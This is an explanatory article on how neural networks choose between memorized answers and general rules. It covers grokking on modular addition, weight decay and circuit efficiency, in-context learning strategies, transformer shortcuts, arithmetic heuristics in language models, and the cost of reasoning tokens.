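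### How the network adds

Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 how a transformer does addition modulo $p$ after grokking. It represents each number $a$ as an angle $\omega a$, where $\omega = 2\pi k/p$ for some whole number $k$. Rotating by the angle for $a$ and then by the angle for $b$ gives the angle for $a + b$. Adding $p$ to a number adds $k$ full turns to its angle, so the final direction depends only on the sum modulo $p$.

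With modulus 7 and $k = 1$, each unit is a turn of 51.4 degrees. The network would add 5 and 4 as follows:

1. The embedding, which turns each input token into a list of numbers, supplies the cosine and sine of each angle. These are −0.223 and −0.975 for the number 5, and −0.901 and −0.434 for the number 4.
2. The middle layers combine them with two trigonometric identities:

$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos \omega a \cos \omega b - \sin \omega a \sin \omega b = 0.200 - 0.423 = -0.223$$

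$$\sin(\omega(a+b)) = \sin \omega a \cos \omega b + \cos \omega a \sin \omega b = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975$$

3. The output layer gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62, 0 and 4 score −0.22, and 5 and 6 score −0.90. The network answers 2, which is correct because 5 + 4 = 7 + 2.

With modulus 113 and $k = 1$, a unit is only 3.2 degrees, so the answers next to the right one score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network therefore adds the scores for several values of $k$. With $k = 1$ and $k = 40$, for example, the right answer scores 2 and the next highest scores 1.91, so the gap is more than 50 times as large.

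### Why weight decay can favour the rule

Varma and colleagues wanted to explain why training would replace stored answers with this algorithm when the network already gets the training examples right. The network gives each possible answer a *logit*, a score it converts into a probability. Once the right answers have the highest logits, scaling up all the logits still lowers the loss. With two possible answers, doubling the logits so that the right answer's lead grows from 2 to 4 reduces the loss from 0.127 to 0.018.

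Larger logits usually take larger weights, and *weight decay*, a standard part of training, penalizes those. Training then minimizes

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

where $\theta$ is the list of weights, $L$ is the ordinary loss, $\|\theta\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. The square root of that sum, $\|\theta\|$, is the *weight norm*.

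In Varma and colleagues' terms, a circuit is *efficient* if it produces large logits with a small weight norm. When a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit both fit the training data, the network can lower the total by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other. They work this out for a simplified network in which each circuit $i$ has an adjustable strength $w_i$ and needs a weight norm of $w_i^{1/\kappa} P_i$. $P_i$ is the norm at standard strength, and $\kappa$ describes how quickly the output grows with the weights. For $\kappa$ below 2, the best strengths satisfy

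$$w_i \propto P_i^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$$

In the simulation, $\kappa$ is 1.2 and the memorizing circuit needs twice the norm of the generalizing one. The exponent is then −3, so the generalizing circuit ends up eight times as strong as the memorizing one. If $\kappa$ is 2 or more, the less efficient circuit disappears.

Efficiency explains why training switches from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing one, but the switch is delayed only if the generalizing circuit is also slower to learn. When Varma and colleagues simulated two circuits that learn equally fast, the test loss fell together with the training loss. When they made the generalizing circuit less efficient than the memorizing one, the test loss never fell.

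The amount of data determines which circuit is more efficient. Each additional training pair is one more answer to store, so memorizing takes more and more weight. The trigonometric algorithm already handles the new pair, so it needs no more weight than before. Storing the answers probably takes less weight than the algorithm for five pairs, but not for thousands. There should be a *critical dataset size* in between, at which the two are equally efficient.

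### Four predictions

Varma and colleagues tested four predictions of this account. The first was that the weight norm needed to produce logits of a given size should grow with the number of training examples for memorizing, but stay the same for generalizing. They trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorized, and selected others in which the trigonometric algorithm produced more than 95 percent of the output. This norm rose with the number of examples in the memorizing networks but not in the generalizing ones, although it varied a lot with the random starting weights in both.

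The account also implies that grokking can be reversed. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until they added perfectly, then continued training them on only a subset of those pairs. When the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100 percent. Varma and colleagues call this *ungrokking*. As they had predicted, test accuracy dropped sharply below a certain subset size, and that size barely changed with the strength of the weight decay. Nine other tasks gave broadly similar results.

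The remaining prediction was that some networks trained near the critical size would end up with both circuits and middling test accuracy. At least 6 of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs did. This is weaker support because the theory allowed this outcome but didn't require it.

The critical dataset size also depended on the starting weights. Networks that had already grokked reached about 70 percent test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs, while one that started from random weights needed about 2,000. In other runs, training from generalizing weights always ended at a lower training loss than training from random weights. The runs from random weights therefore left some optimization error, even though they fit the data.

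### Disputes over weight decay

Power and colleagues had already found that grokking also occurs without weight decay. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their account is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent has an implicit bias with a similar effect. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites an experiment on modular addition without weight decay in which the weight norm rose as the network began to generalize.

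In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) used a teacher network that had grokked addition modulo 113 to train a student on addition modulo 107. The student saw 20 percent of the pairs, too few for it to generalize without the teacher. It generalized even without weight decay, and its weight norm kept growing. Singh and colleagues therefore rule out weight decay and shrinking weights as primary explanations. This seems too strong, because without a teacher, their networks grokked on 30 percent of the pairs with weight decay but had not grokked after 15,000 steps without it. A teacher's probabilities also carry information that the correct answers alone do not.

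Other experiments support a role for weight decay. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares rules for updating the weights, some of which led to grokking on modular addition, while others produced networks that fit the training set but stayed near zero accuracy on the test set. The networks that failed to grok had kept more weight in directions that don't affect the training answers, which decay normally removes. But *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes a study in which too little decay left memorization in place and too much kept the network from forming the general solution.

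The weight norm seems to affect when a network generalizes more than whether it does. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found similar norms at the moment of grokking in five networks and interpreted this as a threshold. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan et al., 2026) tested this idea by rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple $\rho$ of its usual value at grokking. The networks still grokked, but the time they took grew in proportion to $e^{7.5\rho}$, so raising the norm by 10 percent of its usual value roughly doubled the time. Layer normalization, which rescales the values passed between layers, changes this relationship, so the result may not hold for large language models.

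Network size also affects which solution training selects, because larger networks can memorize the same data faster, as well as having more room to memorize it. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained transformers of many sizes on modular division and estimated that the networks can store about 0.785 bits per parameter. Some networks with enough room for all the training answers still generalized without memorizing first. Memorizing is slow when the answers fill much of a network's capacity. The paper's fitted formula gives 37 passes through the data if they fill 10 percent of the capacity, and about 3,100 if they fill half. Grokking begins at roughly the size where memorizing becomes faster than generalizing.

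### Memorizing and generalizing across many tasks

In modular addition, the rule is at least as good as the stored answers on every pair. The comparison is less one-sided when a network learns many related tasks and has to work out from its input which one it faces. This ability to adapt to examples in the input, without any change to the weights, is called *in-context learning*. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied it in small transformers with three kinds of task:

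- **Urns.** The network sees balls drawn from an urn with unknown proportions of each colour and predicts the next ball.
- **Linear regression.** It sees inputs and noisy outputs of a hidden linear function and predicts the next output.
- **Classification.** It sees noisy items labelled 0 or 1, followed by another noisy version of one of them, and predicts the missing label.

Wurgaft and colleagues drew a fixed set of $D$ tasks from a wider distribution and trained each network only on those. $D$ ranged from 4 to 4,096. They compared the networks with two ideal predictors. Let $w$ be whatever defines a task, such as the proportions in an urn, and let $s$ be the examples seen so far. The probabilities that the two predictors give to the next observation $x$ are

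$$M(x \mid s) = \sum_{j=1}^{D} p(w_j \mid s)\, p(x \mid w_j, s) \qquad\qquad G(x \mid s) = \int p(w \mid s)\, p(x \mid w, s)\, dw$$

The *memorizing predictor* $M$ stores the $D$ training tasks and weights each one by how well it explains the examples. The *generalizing predictor* $G$ covers every task in the wider distribution without storing any of them.

For urns with $m$ colours and all proportions equally likely, $G$ reduces to counting. If $n_k$ of the $n$ balls so far had colour $k$, the next ball has that colour with probability

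$$G(k \mid s) = \frac{n_k + 1}{n + m}$$

In linear regression, $G$ is ridge regression, which fits a line while keeping its coefficients small. In classification, $G$ compares the new item with the earlier items in the input and copies the labels of the closest matches, while $M$ uses the labels it has stored and not the earlier items.

Suppose one training urn has 80 percent red balls and the other has 30 percent, and the rest are blue. The network receives the draws red, red, blue. The urns produce this sequence with probabilities $0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.128$ and $0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.063$, so the mostly red urn gets a weight of 0.67. $M$ therefore predicts red with probability $0.67 \times 0.8 + 0.33 \times 0.3 = 0.635$, and $G$ predicts it with probability $(2+1)/(3+2) = 0.6$.

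After red, red, blue, $M$'s prediction of 63.5 percent red is exactly right if the urn is one of the two from training, and $G$'s prediction of 60 percent is exactly right if the urn comes from the wider distribution. On a new urn with 10 percent red balls, $M$ would settle on 30 percent no matter how many balls were drawn, while $G$ would approach 10 percent.

### Loss against complexity

On average, no predictor beats $M$ on the training distribution, yet many of the transformers behaved like $G$, at least for a time. Those trained on few tasks soon memorized them. Those trained on an intermediate number generalized first and then memorized, and those trained on many were still generalizing when training ended. The intermediate case reverses the order seen in grokking, where models memorize first and later replace the stored answers with a general solution that takes longer to learn.

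Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They model the network after $N$ training steps as a mixture of the two predictors:

$$h = \sigma(\eta)\, M + (1 - \sigma(\eta))\, G$$

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,(L_G - L_M) - \ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big)$$

The function $\sigma(\eta) = 1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ turns $\eta$ into a share between 0 and 1. $L_G$ and $L_M$ are the predictors' average losses on training tasks. $K_G$ and $K_M$ are their complexities, estimated as the compressed size, in bits, of their code and stored data. The constant $\alpha$ reflects the diminishing new evidence from additional training, $\beta$ sets how strongly complexity counts, and $\gamma$ scales the evidence.

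For example, if $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$, the loss difference is 0.1 and the complexity term is 20, then $\eta = 0.1\sqrt{N} - 20$. The memorizing share is almost zero after 10,000 steps, one half after 40,000 and 99 percent after 60,000. Doubling the complexity term quadruples the number of steps needed to reach one half, to 160,000.

Adding training tasks raises $K_M$, because $M$ has to store them all. It also shrinks the loss difference, because a larger set of tasks more closely resembles the wider distribution. Both effects delay memorization, and in the urn experiments the delay grew faster than the number of tasks.

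The model fits well with only three free constants per experimental setting. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted these constants on 80 percent of the combinations of $N$ and $D$ and kept the rest for testing. They compared the model's predictions with the transformers' outputs across 72 settings, with 11 training runs each. On average, $R^2$ was 0.97 for regression (1 is a perfect fit), the rank correlation was 0.97 for urns, and the agreement score was 0.92 for classification. The predicted memorizing share also correlated at 0.98 or more with a direct measure of whether each network was closer to $M$ or $G$.

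The model doesn't apply to the earliest part of training, when networks resemble neither predictor. In three classification settings, Wurgaft and colleagues had to multiply the code length of $G$ by five to get a good fit. With a constant step size, some networks also stopped moving towards $M$ earlier than the model predicts.

### The circuits behind the two predictors

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) analyzes the internals of two-layer transformers trained on a similar problem. Each sequence came from one of $K$ ten-state Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one.

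The generalizing networks used an *induction head*, a circuit in which two attention layers find earlier occurrences of the current state and average what came next. The memorizing networks condensed the whole sequence into a *task vector* that identified the chain, and a later layer retrieved that chain's stored probabilities. When Gibson and colleagues replaced the task vector with one from another chain's sequence, the network's predictions followed the other chain.

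They found two thresholds for the number of chains:

| Chains in training | What the network does | What sets the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Memorizes | A race between circuits |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Generalizes, then memorizes | Capacity |
| More than about 7,000 | Generalizes for as long as training continues | None |

The evidence for a race between memorization and the induction head is strong because Gibson and colleagues changed the speed of each. When they slowed the learning of the induction head without changing what the network could compute, the lower threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by giving the network the identity of each chain, the threshold rose about tenfold. They also trained 64 networks on 94 chains, varying only the random starting weights, and found that some soon formed an induction head while others never did.

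The upper threshold of about 7,000 chains is extrapolated from the time a network spends generalizing before it memorizes. With $K$ chains, this time grows roughly as $(7000 - K)^{-2}$, so it is 25 times as long for 6,300 chains as for 3,500. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains that networks memorize, puts the limit at about 5,000. In a simplified network, removing one layer from the part that reads the task vector lowered the limit tenfold, which suggests that retrieving the stored probabilities is the bottleneck.

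The formula from Wurgaft and colleagues has no such limit. In their model, $M$ eventually takes over whenever it has a lower loss, though this may take an extremely long time. The formula also gives a single answer for each $N$ and $D$, so it can't describe runs with identical settings that learn different programs. Slowing one circuit changes neither the predictors' losses nor the length of their code, yet it can change which program the network learns. The complexity term may therefore partly be a proxy for learning speed.

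### Resource limits and resource prices

Bounded optimality treats the machine's resources as limits, so a program that fits within them gains nothing by using less. Weight decay instead penalizes large weights, even though they use no more of the machine's resources than small ones. A weight of 3 takes up the same 16 bits as a weight of 0.003, and multiplying by it takes the same time.

Weight decay does no harm when the program it favours is also one of the best. A complete table for addition modulo 113 takes about 87,000 bits. Varma and colleagues' network has about 226,000 weights, so at 0.785 bits each it could hold the table twice over. The table and the trigonometric algorithm, which weight decay favours, would both score 1, so both would be bounded-optimal.

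If the training set is incomplete, weight decay can even help. The algorithm and a table of the training answers score equally well on the sample, but above the critical size weight decay favours the algorithm, which works on every pair. Below that size, it favours the table. A network that ungroks starts out bounded-optimal and gets worse with training, although the machine, the environments and the performance measure stay the same. If it ends up with the right answers to only 390 pairs, its shortfall is 0.97.

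When programs have the same loss on the training sample, any positive weight decay ranks them in the same order, which is why its strength hardly affected where ungrokking began. The strength matters when their losses differ. Suppose program A has an expected loss of 0.30 and a squared weight norm of 100, while program B has a loss of 0.28 and a squared norm of 200. If the penalty is $\lambda/2$ times the squared norm, then $\lambda = 0.001$ gives totals of 0.35 for A and 0.38 for B, so A is selected even though B has the lower expected loss and also fits the machine. With $\lambda = 0.0001$, the totals are 0.305 and 0.290, so B is selected.

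This gives a bound on what the price can cost. Let $\theta^*$ be the best weights for the machine and $\hat\theta$ the weights that minimize expected loss plus penalty. The total for $\hat\theta$ can't exceed the total for $\theta^*$, so

$$L(\hat\theta) - L(\theta^*) \;\leq\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\|\theta^*\|^2 - \|\hat\theta\|^2\right)$$

In the example with $\lambda = 0.001$, the bound is 0.05 and the actual loss is 0.02. A weak enough penalty can therefore cause only a small loss by itself, though the bound does not include estimation and optimization error.

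Training can also favour simple solutions without weight decay. Wurgaft and colleagues didn't use weight decay to bring about the change from generalizing to memorizing, yet their networks behaved as if complexity were penalized. They call this behaviour approximately optimal, given a preference for simple solutions and an inefficient use of data. Both are properties of the training process, so a network can be rational in their sense and still fall short of the best program its machine can run.

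A network trained on 1,000 Markov chains first forms an induction head and later memorizes the chains. If we judge the networks only on those 1,000 chains, the earlier network has a shortfall of at least the difference in loss between it and the later one. If we judge them on new chains, the earlier network is better, and further training increases the shortfall.

With more than 7,000 chains, limited capacity works against memorizing, as does the penalty. Even then, the induction head may not be the best program for the training chains. A network that stored a few common patterns and used the induction head for everything else might do slightly better, if it had room for both.

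The penalty on complexity seems to depend to some extent on the machine. In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, wider networks had a lower $\beta$ and memorized more, as if complexity were penalized less. Song and Ye's networks took far longer to memorize when the answers filled more of their capacity. A penalty that rises steeply as capacity runs out acts much like a limit, but a penalty that is already high when plenty of capacity remains can keep a network from using capacity that would improve its score.

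## Heuristics and shortcuts inside trained networks

Many trained networks contain something between a stored table and a general rule. A *heuristic* is a simple rule that narrows down the answer or gets it right for some inputs, and a *shortcut* reaches the answer in fewer steps than the obvious procedure. Neither is necessarily a fault, even where a textbook algorithm exists, because bounded optimality depends only on a program's score. A heuristic adds to the shortfall only if the same machine could run a better program without it. If the better method needs more layers than the machine has, or takes capacity from something more useful, the heuristic may be part of $l_{\text{opt}}$.

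### Sixty-four steps in six layers

Suppose a network reads 64 bits and has to give the running parity, or whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The obvious procedure keeps one bit of memory and flips it at every 1. This takes 64 sequential steps, so a transformer with 12 layers can't run the procedure this way in one forward pass.

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, a 2026 paper, describes a faster way to compute the parity of a sequence by combining the bits in pairs, then the pairs in fours, and so on. For the bits 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0, the pairs have parities 1, 0, 1 and 0, the two groups of four have parities 1 and 1, and the whole sequence has parity 0. Each layer doubles the length covered, so 64 bits take six layers.

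A transformer can also use a single layer to count the 1s and check whether the total is odd. An attention head averages the bits, and the small network that follows it uses the average to work out whether the count is odd. That network must grow with the length of the input because it has to handle every possible count, of which there are 65 for a 64-bit input.

| Method | 64 bits | 1,024 bits |
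|---|---|---|
| One bit at a time | 64 steps | 1,024 steps |
| Pairwise combination | 6 layers | 10 layers |
| Count and remainder | 1 layer | 1 layer, but wider |

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) prove in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that shortcuts exist for every process with a fixed number of states in which the next state depends only on the current state and the next input. These shortcuts combine the inputs before the state is known. In the parity example, each bit is an instruction to keep or flip the memory, and two flips in a row amount to a keep. Any two neighbouring instructions can be combined into one this way, so $T$ steps take about $\log_2 T$ layers.

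A transformer needs only a fixed number of layers to simulate any process that can be built from counters and overwritable memory cells. A process that tracks the order of five objects through arbitrary rearrangements cannot be built this way. No transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can simulate it for sequences of every length unless $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains every problem that logarithmic-depth circuits can solve, which most theorists doubt.

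### How trained shortcuts performed

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 processes, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every process, at least one network was more than 99 percent accurate on new sequences. Reaching that accuracy took two layers for parity and 13 for rearrangements of five objects. In one task, an agent moves along a row of squares with a wall at each end. A two-layer shortcut finds the last time the agent was at a wall and adds up the moves since then. Some attention heads in the trained networks picked out the moments when the agent was at a wall.

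These accuracies come from the best of 20 runs. On parity with four layers, the best run scored 100 percent and the median run 80.9 percent. The same architecture therefore has better weights than the ones the median run found.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 40 bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Accuracy dropped sharply when they made the sequences longer or changed the proportion of 1s. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one input at a time, kept perfect accuracy. The likely reason is that the transformers count the 1s and handle only familiar counts reliably. Only about one in 11,000 training sequences has eight or fewer 1s, but 98 percent of sequences do when each bit has a 10 percent chance of being 1. Getting the final parity wrong on all those low counts would therefore lower accuracy on the training distribution by less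 than 0.01 percentage points.

Transformers also stayed accurate when they wrote down the state after every input and had a built-in preference for recent tokens. This is slower than the shortcut, because 40 bits take 40 rounds. The step-by-step program is better if the machine has time for those rounds, but it can't run on a machine that has to answer after one forward pass.

Networks with similar scores can also use different methods. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) reports two methods in language models trained to track rearrangements. Some models combined neighbouring steps, much as in the pairwise method. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders.

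### A bag of heuristics for arithmetic

A language model does arithmetic with the same weights it uses for everything else. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked for the circuit responsible for arithmetic in four models, including Meta's Llama 3 8B. They gave the model a problem such as "226 − 68 =", replaced one component's output with that component's output on a different problem, and measured how much the answer changed. A few attention heads carry the numbers and the operation to the last position, where later layers produce the answer. On problems the model could solve, the circuit accounted for 96 percent of the full model's score for the right answer.

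About 200 units (1.5 percent) in each of the later layers were enough for each operation. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of these units to simple rules. For example, one unit favours answers between 150 and 180 in subtraction, and others respond when the first number is even. Together, such rules can pick out an answer even if none can do it alone. For 226 − 68, three rules might favour answers between 150 and 180, answers between 140 and 165, and answers ending in 8. Only 158, the correct answer, satisfies all three.

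"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" describes how a language model does arithmetic as a *bag of heuristics*, a collection of units that apply simple rules. Switching off all the units for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the problems where that rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent. The model made mistakes because its rules gave the right answer slightly too little support. It didn't lack relevant rules, since the problems it got wrong had more of them on average. In versions of another model, Pythia-6.9B, saved during training, the heuristics built up gradually, without the switch between mechanisms seen in grokking.

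### Rough and exact paths

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They approximated parts of the model with 30 million units that are easier to interpret, and identified which of them led to the answer. One path estimates a sum near 92. Another looks up the last digit of the sum, which is 5 when the numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1 (also reported in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025).

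Combining the estimated sum with the exact last digit gives the right answer whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. If the true sum is 95 and the estimate is 89, the nearest number ending in 5 is 85, which is wrong by 10. A combination of heuristics can therefore be as accurate as a textbook algorithm, but it becomes less accurate the more often the estimate is too far off. The method also saves memory, because a full addition table for the numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries, while a table of last digits has only 100.

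The same units also work outside plain arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model used its lookup for 6 and 9 when predicting a journal article's publication year from the volume number. Replacing it with the lookup for 9 and 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition for questions about months and other cycles. Reusing one circuit for several tasks leaves more capacity for others, though a program with a large shortfall could also reuse circuits. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

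In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark instead describe the mechanism as a single algorithm. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, which combines steady growth with repeating cycles. For example, a cycle of length 10 tracks the last digit. They propose that the models add by rotating these representations, much as small networks do in modular addition. Nikankin and colleagues consider such cycles only part of the mechanism. The disagreement may partly be about description, since a unit that responds to sums ending in 8 could be called a separate heuristic or part of a rotation.

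The input format affects which method a network learns. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that networks trained only on addition developed circular representations when numbers spanned several tokens, which required them to compute sums modulo 1,000. When each number was one token, the representations depended on the optimizer. Even a sound method can fail if the network executes it imprecisely. *Close enough?* (2026) cites research that traces off-by-one errors in sums of large numbers to noise in the carry signal.

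### Which skills get the capacity

A rough method for arithmetic may be the right choice if the network has better uses for its capacity. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose a simple account of how networks divide it up. They assume that prediction depends on many separate skills and facts, called *quanta*, which a network has either learned or not. It learns the most frequently used ones first. The $k$-th most common skill helps on a share of tokens

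$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

If every skill lowers the loss by the same amount where it applies, the reducible loss after $n$ skills is proportional to the total share of the skills still missing:

$$L_n - L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; \text{constant} \times n^{-\alpha}$$

If every skill also takes the same number of parameters, $n$ grows in proportion to the network's size $N$, and the reducible loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. The model explains how the average loss can fall smoothly while individual skills appear suddenly. For the Pythia language models, Michaud and colleagues measured $\alpha = 0.083$, so doubling the parameters removes about 5.6 percent of the reducible loss.

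One test of the idea used 500 artificial tasks that appeared with unequal frequency. Each task was to compute the parity of three bits, which is few enough for gradient descent to learn. The network learned each task abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the average loss followed a smooth curve.

The evidence from language models is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by how similarly they would change the weights, on the assumption that similar changes indicate a shared skill. The group sizes fell with a slope of −1.24 instead of the predicted −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the prediction, but also with many others. Slopes between −1.04 and −1.44 correspond to the reducible loss falling by 3 to 26 percent with each doubling. Most tokens also improved at several network sizes, which fits the model only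 if several skills contribute to each token.

Later evidence is mixed on whether networks learn skills in distinct steps. Wang found that the loss on individual tokens tends to fall within a limited stretch of training, which supports the idea. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites similar breakthroughs in groups of examples, hidden by the average loss. But *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quantization model usually treats skills as independent, although some build on others. If a common skill builds on a rarer one, the network may have to learn the rarer one first.

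Learning skills in order of frequency is the best use of limited capacity only if they cost the same and help equally when used. Suppose a network has room for 6 units of capacity:

| Skill | Share of tokens it helps | Capacity it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 6 |
| B | 7% | 3 |
| C | 6% | 3 |

A network that chooses what to learn by frequency learns A and improves its predictions on 10 percent of tokens. Learning B and C instead would improve predictions on 13 percent, if they apply to different tokens. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives a formal version of the model in which resource requirements can differ, but its idealized learner still chooses by frequency and would learn A.

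A good fit to the scaling curve doesn't show that a network uses its capacity well. If every skill used twice as many parameters as it needed, the curve would have the same exponent, and the reducible loss would be only about 6 percent higher at every size.

### A test in three steps

To tell whether a heuristic is a defect, a judge can:

1. find the circuit and measure its size and score;
2. bound the score that the best circuit of the same size could achieve on the same inputs;
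3. compare the two.

A trained network's accuracy alone doesn't show how far its heuristics fall short of the best solution that would fit in the network. Suppose an arithmetic circuit with 3,200 units uses heuristics and solves 80 percent of problems. If someone writes a circuit of the same size that fits into the same network and solves 95 percent, the heuristics are at least 15 percentage points below the best possible score. If a proof shows that no such circuit can solve more than 82 percent, they are at most 2 points below it.

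Arithmetic circuits have to be compared at equal size because a larger circuit would take capacity from other skills. If one token in 10,000 requires arithmetic, going from 80 to 100 percent accuracy fixes one token in 50,000. If the extra capacity could fix one token in 40,000 elsewhere, the network should keep the less accurate arithmetic circuit. Shared units also complicate the comparison. In Llama 3 8B, only about 45 percent of the important units for each operation were unique to it, so a redesign for subtraction could damage addition.

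Researchers have rarely bounded how well the best circuit of the same size as a trained network could perform, and none of the studies of arithmetic in language models described here does so. Such a bound is easiest to find for small tasks with a known perfect solution, such as parity or the tasks whose networks Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved exact.

The closest thing to a test of this kind for arithmetic is ten-digit addition. In *MicroAdder*, Zarechnev and Claude (2026) trained a 57-parameter transformer that made no errors on 10,010 test problems. They compared it with handwritten networks of 36 to 40 parameters and called the difference in size the *discoverability gap*. But Papailiopoulos's leaderboard includes a handwritten network with 10 parameters, so the earlier handwritten networks were far from the smallest possible. Using this network raises the ratio of trained to handwritten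 parameters from about 1.4 to 5.7.

The trained network already answers every test problem correctly, so the ratio is not a shortfall. In a language model, the extra parameters would matter if they could improve other predictions.

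## How well reasoning models spend their thinking time

Unlike a network that answers after one forward pass, a *reasoning model* writes out its working first, so its weights determine both how long it takes and how often it is right. Russell and Subramanian developed their framework for agents that face this trade-off between time and accuracy, and *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (2026) traces current research on how language models should use their computation partly to that framework.

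### A price on each token

Some tasks have no deadline, but every second of delay costs something, as when a taxi is waiting. Russell and Subramanian call this a *fixed time cost*. Without a deadline, the machine runs its whole sequence of rules, so a program's value is the quality of its best rule minus $c$ times the total run time. Their Theorem 2 states that the bounded-optimal program is a single rule, the one with the highest

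$$q_i - c\,t_i$$

Any other rule in the sequence would only take up time, since the machine would never act on it. A steadily growing penalty for delay is an approximation for short delays, because utility has a finite range.

For a reasoning model, run time is the number of tokens $n$. Suppose that accuracy after $n$ tokens is $1 - e^{-n/1000}$ and each token costs $c$. The net value is $1 - e^{-n/1000} - cn$, and its slope is zero where

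$$\frac{e^{-n/1000}}{1000} = c \qquad\text{or}\qquad n = 1000 \ln \frac{1}{1000c}$$

If $c = 0.0001$, a right answer is worth 10,000 tokens. The best length is then 2,303 tokens, which gives 90 percent accuracy and a net value of 0.670. If $c = 0.00001$, the best length is 4,605 tokens, with 99 percent accuracy and a net value of 0.944. If $c$ is 0.001 or more, the model should answer immediately.

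Real models come with effort settings, to which the theorem applies directly. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports how often GPT-5 mini chose an optimal move in tic-tac-toe at three settings. The last column follows from Theorem 2:

| Effort | Optimal moves | Tokens per move | Best setting if an optimal move is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
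| Low | 75.8% | 351 | Less than 3,200 tokens |
| Medium | 88.7% | 763 | 3,200 to 32,500 tokens |
| High | 92.2% | 1,899 | More than 32,500 tokens |

The boundary between the medium and high settings is uncertain because the confidence intervals for their accuracy overlap. If we count the chip itself as the machine, none of the three settings is bounded-optimal, since a few lines of ordinary code can play tic-tac-toe perfectly.

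### Easy questions and hopeless ones

Questions differ in how much reasoning they need. If accuracy is $1 - e^{-n/k}$, with a larger $k$ for harder questions, the best length is $k \ln(1/(kc))$:

| $k$ | Best length at $c = 0.0001$ | Best length at $c = 0.00001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 782 | 1,243 |
| 1,000 | 2,303 | 4,605 |
| 5,000 | 3,466 | 14,979 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 23,026 |

The best reasoning length first rises with difficulty and then drops to zero, so whether a model should give up on a hard question can depend on the penalty for thinking time. Lowering that penalty should also lengthen reasoning by a smaller percentage on easy questions than on hard ones.

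Stopping after a fixed number of tokens is inefficient because the model could use its reasoning so far to decide when to stop. Suppose the accuracy curve for $k = 1{,}000$ arises because the model finds the answer at a random moment, after 1,000 tokens on average. If the model can't detect when this has happened, its best policy at $c = 0.0001$ is to always stop after 2,303 tokens, and on average 61 percent of those tokens come after it has found the answer. A model that can detect the answer and stop immediately is always right, uses 1,000 tokens on average and has a net value of 0.9 instead of 0.67.

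### Overthinking

*Overthinking* is reasoning that continues after further tokens no longer help enough to justify the extra computation. *MetaCtrl* (2026) describes it as a failure of *metareasoning*, which is reasoning about what to reason about and when to stop.

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) tested six open models, which used 8,281 thinking tokens per question on average. By its measure, 64 percent of the thinking came after accuracy had peaked. Late steps mostly left accuracy unchanged, and when they did change it, they increasingly lowered it. But the 64 percent is calculated in hindsight, and the best fixed length in the example above has a similar share of late thinking. The figure shows how much thinking a model could skip if it could detect when its answer was finished, which may be hard to do.

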